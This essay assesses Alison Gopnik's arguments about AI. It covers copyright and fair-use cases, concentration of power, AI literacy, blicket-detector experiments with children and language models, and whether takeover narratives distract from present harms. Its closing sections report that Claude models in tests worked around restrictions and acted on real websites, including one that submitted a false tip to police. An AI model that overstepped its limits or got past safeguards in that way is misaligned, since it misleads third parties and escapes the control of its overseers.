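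Creators have had trouble winning in court with this complaint. On 1 October 2026, Engadget reported that a judge had dismissed lawsuits claiming that Google's AI Overviews siphon off web traffic (Campbell 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*). According to the report, Google may have a search monopoly, but neither suit made a compelling case that it was using that monopoly to take traffic from websites.

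Gopnik wants creators to share in the profits from models trained on their work, but she told Eagleman that copyright is a poor tool for this. It stops someone from taking another writer's words, but a model can explain Gopnik's views on children's learning without repeating a sentence from her books. Copyright doesn't protect facts and ideas, which are often what a user wants from the model. Her account leaves out that a company first makes complete copies of the books to train a model. American courts must decide whether that copying is "fair use", an exception that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

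The rulings so far have been mixed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that two June 2025 decisions depended on their particular facts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown harm to their market, and suggested that others might win with better evidence.

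In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had built a legal search tool with material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) reads it as a general rule against unlicensed training wherever creators can sell licences. That seems too strong, because the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to spread. In November, Williams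 (2026) still described the question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the *Bartz* case, which Mills says won approval in July 2026. It comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, before legal costs. The settlement compensates for pirated copies, so it is not really the payment Gopnik has in mind. A company that buys one copy of each book and scans it could rely on the same judge's ruling and owe the authors nothing more.

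Eagleman also mentioned "digital dividends", in which an author whose work supplied 0.1 percent of an answer gets a few pennies each time. The answer would have to earn $20 for that share to be worth two cents. If it earns one cent, the author gets a thousandth of a cent, and it would take 300 million such answers to match the $3,000 from the settlement. The scheme also requires measuring what each book contributed, and there is no record of this in the model. A fee for using a whole collection would avoid this measurement, but someone would still have to divide the money.

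Eagleman objected that human authors also learn from other people's books and lectures and remix what they learn. Gopnik answered that books would not be worth reading if they only summarized earlier work. Her answer explains why society needs creators, but not why a model's owner should pay them when someone who learns from a library book does not. Farrell's argument is stronger, because a model used by millions might replace a writer's whole market, which a single reader seldom does. It remains uncertain who would receive the money. Large publishers could win a law by speaking for authors, as the booksellers did in 1710.

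### Who will own the models?

Gopnik also told Eagleman that it is dangerous for a few big companies to monopolize AI. He said he had "no worries about that", because new technologies start out expensive and become cheap. He noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly built its model for $6 million instead of billions, and that people now have printers on their desks where once only a few had a press. Gopnik called this "partly true", but answered that everything still depends on very expensive pre-training, and that DeepSeek seemed to have used pre-training that others had already done.

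Neither of them had the DeepSeek case quite right. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at just under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. But the company did pre-train its own model, on nearly 15 trillion pieces of text. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had also used output from OpenAI's models.

Eagleman is right that people can now download capable models and run them without the developer's permission. His printer comparison shows why this may not be enough. A desk printer lets anyone make a pamphlet, but it doesn't give them a newspaper's readers. Similarly, a small company with a cheap model doesn't get Google's position at the top of a search page. Farrell and colleagues expect power to move toward those who can fully deploy large models and away from those who supply the data. Gopnik has named no remedy for this, such as breaking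 up companies, publicly funding models or requiring companies to share them.

### Teaching people when to distrust a model

Gopnik told Cowen that schools should teach AI in the same spirit as they teach reading, calculation and internet use, including how it produces both true information and information that is "completely false". As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act required companies that develop or use AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough, but this requirement did not cover schoolchildren.

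The lesson is harder to teach for AI than for print. A reader can learn that one newspaper is careful and another isn't, and that judgment may hold for years. A chatbot can give a correct answer and an invented one in the same confident tone, so a student who has heard only a general warning won't know which answer to check. A new version may also be much more or less reliable than the last. Gopnik sees the beginnings of a norm among children, who already tell one another that one YouTube channel is full of nonsense and another is better.

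## Are these dangers more pressing than those of AI that acts on its own?

Gopnik has ranked the dangers in much the same order since before ChatGPT. In 2022 she called the fear of a malign superintelligence, a machine that outthinks people and turns against them, "overblown". At a Santa Fe Institute seminar that September, she put it far down her list of worries. In their joint paper of March 2025, Gopnik, Farrell and colleagues went further, writing that the story of large models as superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from real problems. Gopnik repeated the charge at her Los Angeles talk in 2026. The John Templeton Foundation reports that she described the usual villain as "a smarter nerd than the smart nerds in Silicon Valley", which people assume will therefore take over the world.

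Gopnik thinks these dangers are more pressing than those of AI that acts on its own. She argues that current models are not agents, that a new medium changes society more than a new agent does, and that stories about AI takeover distract people from present harms.

### Children, GPT-3 and the blicket detector

Much of Gopnik's evidence that models are not agents comes from the "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. Some boxes need one blicket and others need two together, so a player has to work out both which objects are blickets and what kind of rule the box follows.

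*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) introduced an online version. Children aged four to six saw a few demonstrations on two machines and then played freely with a third. According to Brown, Gopnik said in her 2023 talk that most four-year-olds understood the machine within 20 trials and that the language models did much worse.

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) gave written descriptions of the demonstrations to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. GPT-3 always named the real blickets but added between one and seven wrong objects, including some from other machines. PaLM gave a fully correct answer in four of eight set-ups. Yiu and colleagues wrote that language models struggled with the task, which is accurate for GPT-3 but slightly understates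 PaLM's performance.

The comparison was uneven because the children had to find the evidence themselves, while the models couldn't touch the machine and were given all the evidence by the researchers. Since GPT-3 had no chance to explore, its mistakes were failures to reason from evidence and don't show that it is bad at exploring.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave the exploring version of the test to a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which chose its own trials on a simulated machine. An answer counted only if it gave both the exact set of blickets and the rule. The model was right every time, and guessing would seldom work because five objects allow 57 distinguishable machines.

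The researchers then made the task harder by secretly changing the rule after the machine had lit up a few times. In runs where the model kept testing long enough to see the old rule fail, it found an easy new rule 79 times out of 81. When the new rule required three objects at once, it succeeded in 80 percent of such runs. Extra software that divided the work into stages and flagged a possible rule change raised that 80 percent to 100 percent.

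| Learner | Who chose the trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | The children | Most understood within 20 trials |
| GPT-3 | The researchers | 0 of 4 answers fully correct |
| PaLM | The researchers | 4 of 8 answers fully correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard rules | The model | 100% correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, secret change to a hard rule | The model | 80% correct |

Most of the researchers work at Amigo AI, the company whose extra software they were testing. They write that current AI agents can't revise the range of explanations they consider, but the plain model's scores don't fit that claim well. The model did struggle with unreliable machines. When the right objects worked only 70 percent of the time, it was correct in about three-quarters of runs, with or without the extra software.

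Gopnik could answer that Sonnet 4.5 had probably read about blicket detectors and learned a strategy from papers like hers. But it can't have learned the answers from those papers, because the researchers assigned the blickets at random. At least on this task, the earlier contrast between four-year-olds and GPT-3 doesn't apply to Sonnet 4.5.

### What would change her mind

In her exchange with Cowen about reasoning models, Gopnik said she would be impressed by an AI that designed experiments and learned something about the world that the people around it didn't know. Cowen said AI already did this in biology. She compared the models to a child in a multiplication class who has learned the formula, but she also said "we don't know" and that the answer would be clear from the outcomes. Her standard in Los Angeles was higher. A system would have to explore the external world by itself and change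 what it thinks as a result.

The blicket results partly answer this question. Sonnet 4.5 chose its own trials, and when one contradicted the old rule, it usually worked out the new one. But the researchers had set the rules, so the model learned nothing that people didn't already know. Its instructions also named the two kinds of rule it might find.

The theorems and small discoveries that Cowen mentioned count as new knowledge. But a proof doesn't require contact with the external world, so a theorem doesn't meet the Los Angeles standard.

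Sonnet 4.5 did run experiments, but inside a computer and on a task that people had set. Gopnik told Cowen about her son at two, who had a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged the avocado, picked it up and turned it over, and hardly tried to eat it. No one had given him a question to answer. She told Eagleman that her group was asking what would happen if an AI system that learns by trial and error sought information instead of a high score. She thinks that would be much closer to what children do.

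On this evidence, Gopnik has received part of what she asked for, namely some new knowledge and a model that changes its conclusions after running its own tests in a simulation. Her guess to Eagleman in May 2025 that large models were reaching their limits now looks wrong. Hallucination rates, for example, have fallen sharply in some models. The joint paper's claim that scaling alone won't turn large models into agents looks more accurate, since Sonnet 4.5 could run its trials only because researchers had connected it to the simulated machine.

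A bigger problem is that her test measures how a system learns, while the danger depends on what it can do. An agent could empty a bank account without having a toddler's curiosity. Gopnik's own research strengthens this objection. She told Cowen that there is no single general intelligence, because the abilities that help someone explore are in tension with those needed to reach a particular goal. If she is right, a system could remain worse than a two-year-old at exploring while becoming very good at carrying out instructions.

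### One kitten or many agents

Gopnik's comparison of a kitten with the printing press concerns a single new agent, but companies can run agents in large numbers. Alderete and colleagues ran 2,541 sessions with their blicket-testing agents for about $1,950, or less than 80 cents per session. Print changed the world because another copy of a page cost so little, and software agents, unlike kittens, can also be copied cheaply.

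Those agents also fit Gopnik's stone soup picture, since the model behind them had learned from text that people wrote. A system can draw on people's knowledge and still act as an agent.

History also doesn't show that media always matter more than agents. The Europeans who reached the Americas after 1492 were capable agents who came in large numbers. They and the diseases they carried transformed societies there at least as much as print transformed Europe.

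AI agents can also do harm without any plans of their own. The John Templeton Foundation notes that in the week of Gopnik's Los Angeles talk, news broke that the US military was using AI to help plan attacks and power autonomous weapons. Such a weapon could kill the wrong people while doing what its owner built it to do. This danger fits neither side of Gopnik's comparison between the harms of a new medium and those of a malign superintelligence.

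### Does the takeover story distract people?

The joint paper does not measure the distraction it describes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for it in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe, but not less about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

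This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger stops readers from worrying about the other. It is weaker evidence about governments, newspapers and universities. Their time is limited, so a committee that discusses superintelligence has less time for libel, and a few headlines can't show how these institutions divide their time and money over several years.

One good example for Gopnik is a US executive order from September 2026 that told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* The name encourages people to see even a spam filter as a powerful mind, although the order didn't change the legal definition.

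Other evidence suggests that work on one concern can support work on the other. Besides its labelling duties, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks. In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies under California's laws against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal, the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Public Citizen was thus able to use fears of an AI takeover in a case about business practices.

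Even if takeover stories distract people, that doesn't make a takeover unlikely. The distraction argument supports Gopnik's ranking only if she has already shown that the danger of a takeover is small or far away.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, the month of Gopnik's essay, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed a series of such incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

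The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The tip was misinformation, the first danger on Gopnik's list, and it came from a system that acted on its own. In her historical examples, a person always decided to publish. Luther took his ideas to a printer, and the French pamphleteers chose to sell their lies. Here a model both wrote and submitted the false statement. Teaching users when to distrust a chatbot wouldn't have helped, because no user was reading an answer.

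An older kind of check did help, since the tip was treated as spam before it could mislead an investigation. That is roughly what an editor does with a bad story. But police can sort out false tips only while there are few enough of them. If agents sent 10,000 a day and each took five minutes to check, the work would take more than 800 staff hours a day. The main danger would then be losing a true tip.

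### Can the same rules cover both dangers?

The case also suggests the best defence of Gopnik's view. Anthropic didn't need a theory of artificial minds to respond to it. The company was responsible for the system and could disconnect it from the internet. A law that makes companies pay for the damage their systems do could apply equally to a false answer and to a false police report. Like the electrical codes that prevent fires, such a law wouldn't depend on whether the thing it regulates has intentions.

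Gopnik doesn't rule out future agents, either. Farrell and colleagues write that an artificial system could in principle find out truths as people do, since human brains can. They treat how much to worry about such systems as an open question, separate from the effects of current models. In early 2025 it was reasonable to prioritize harms that already had victims. Outside auditors, incident reports and clear liability would also help if more capable agents arrived later.

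This defence works less well for very large accidents. Insurers learned to make wiring safer because they paid for many small fires. Suppose, for illustration, that agents had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, but a typical decade would have no accident and so no claims to learn from. If the accident did happen, no company could pay for it. Gopnik has not given a probability for such an event, so it is unclear whether she thinks it very unlikely or just too distant to plan for now.

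An AI agent, unlike a faulty wire, can also look for a way around its safeguards, and the Claude models in Anthropic's report often worked around restrictions. A safety code for agents would have to account for this, and inspectors would need to test a system before it had access to anything valuable. Penalties after the fact may be enough for most false answers, but they would come too late if an agent shut down a hospital's network.
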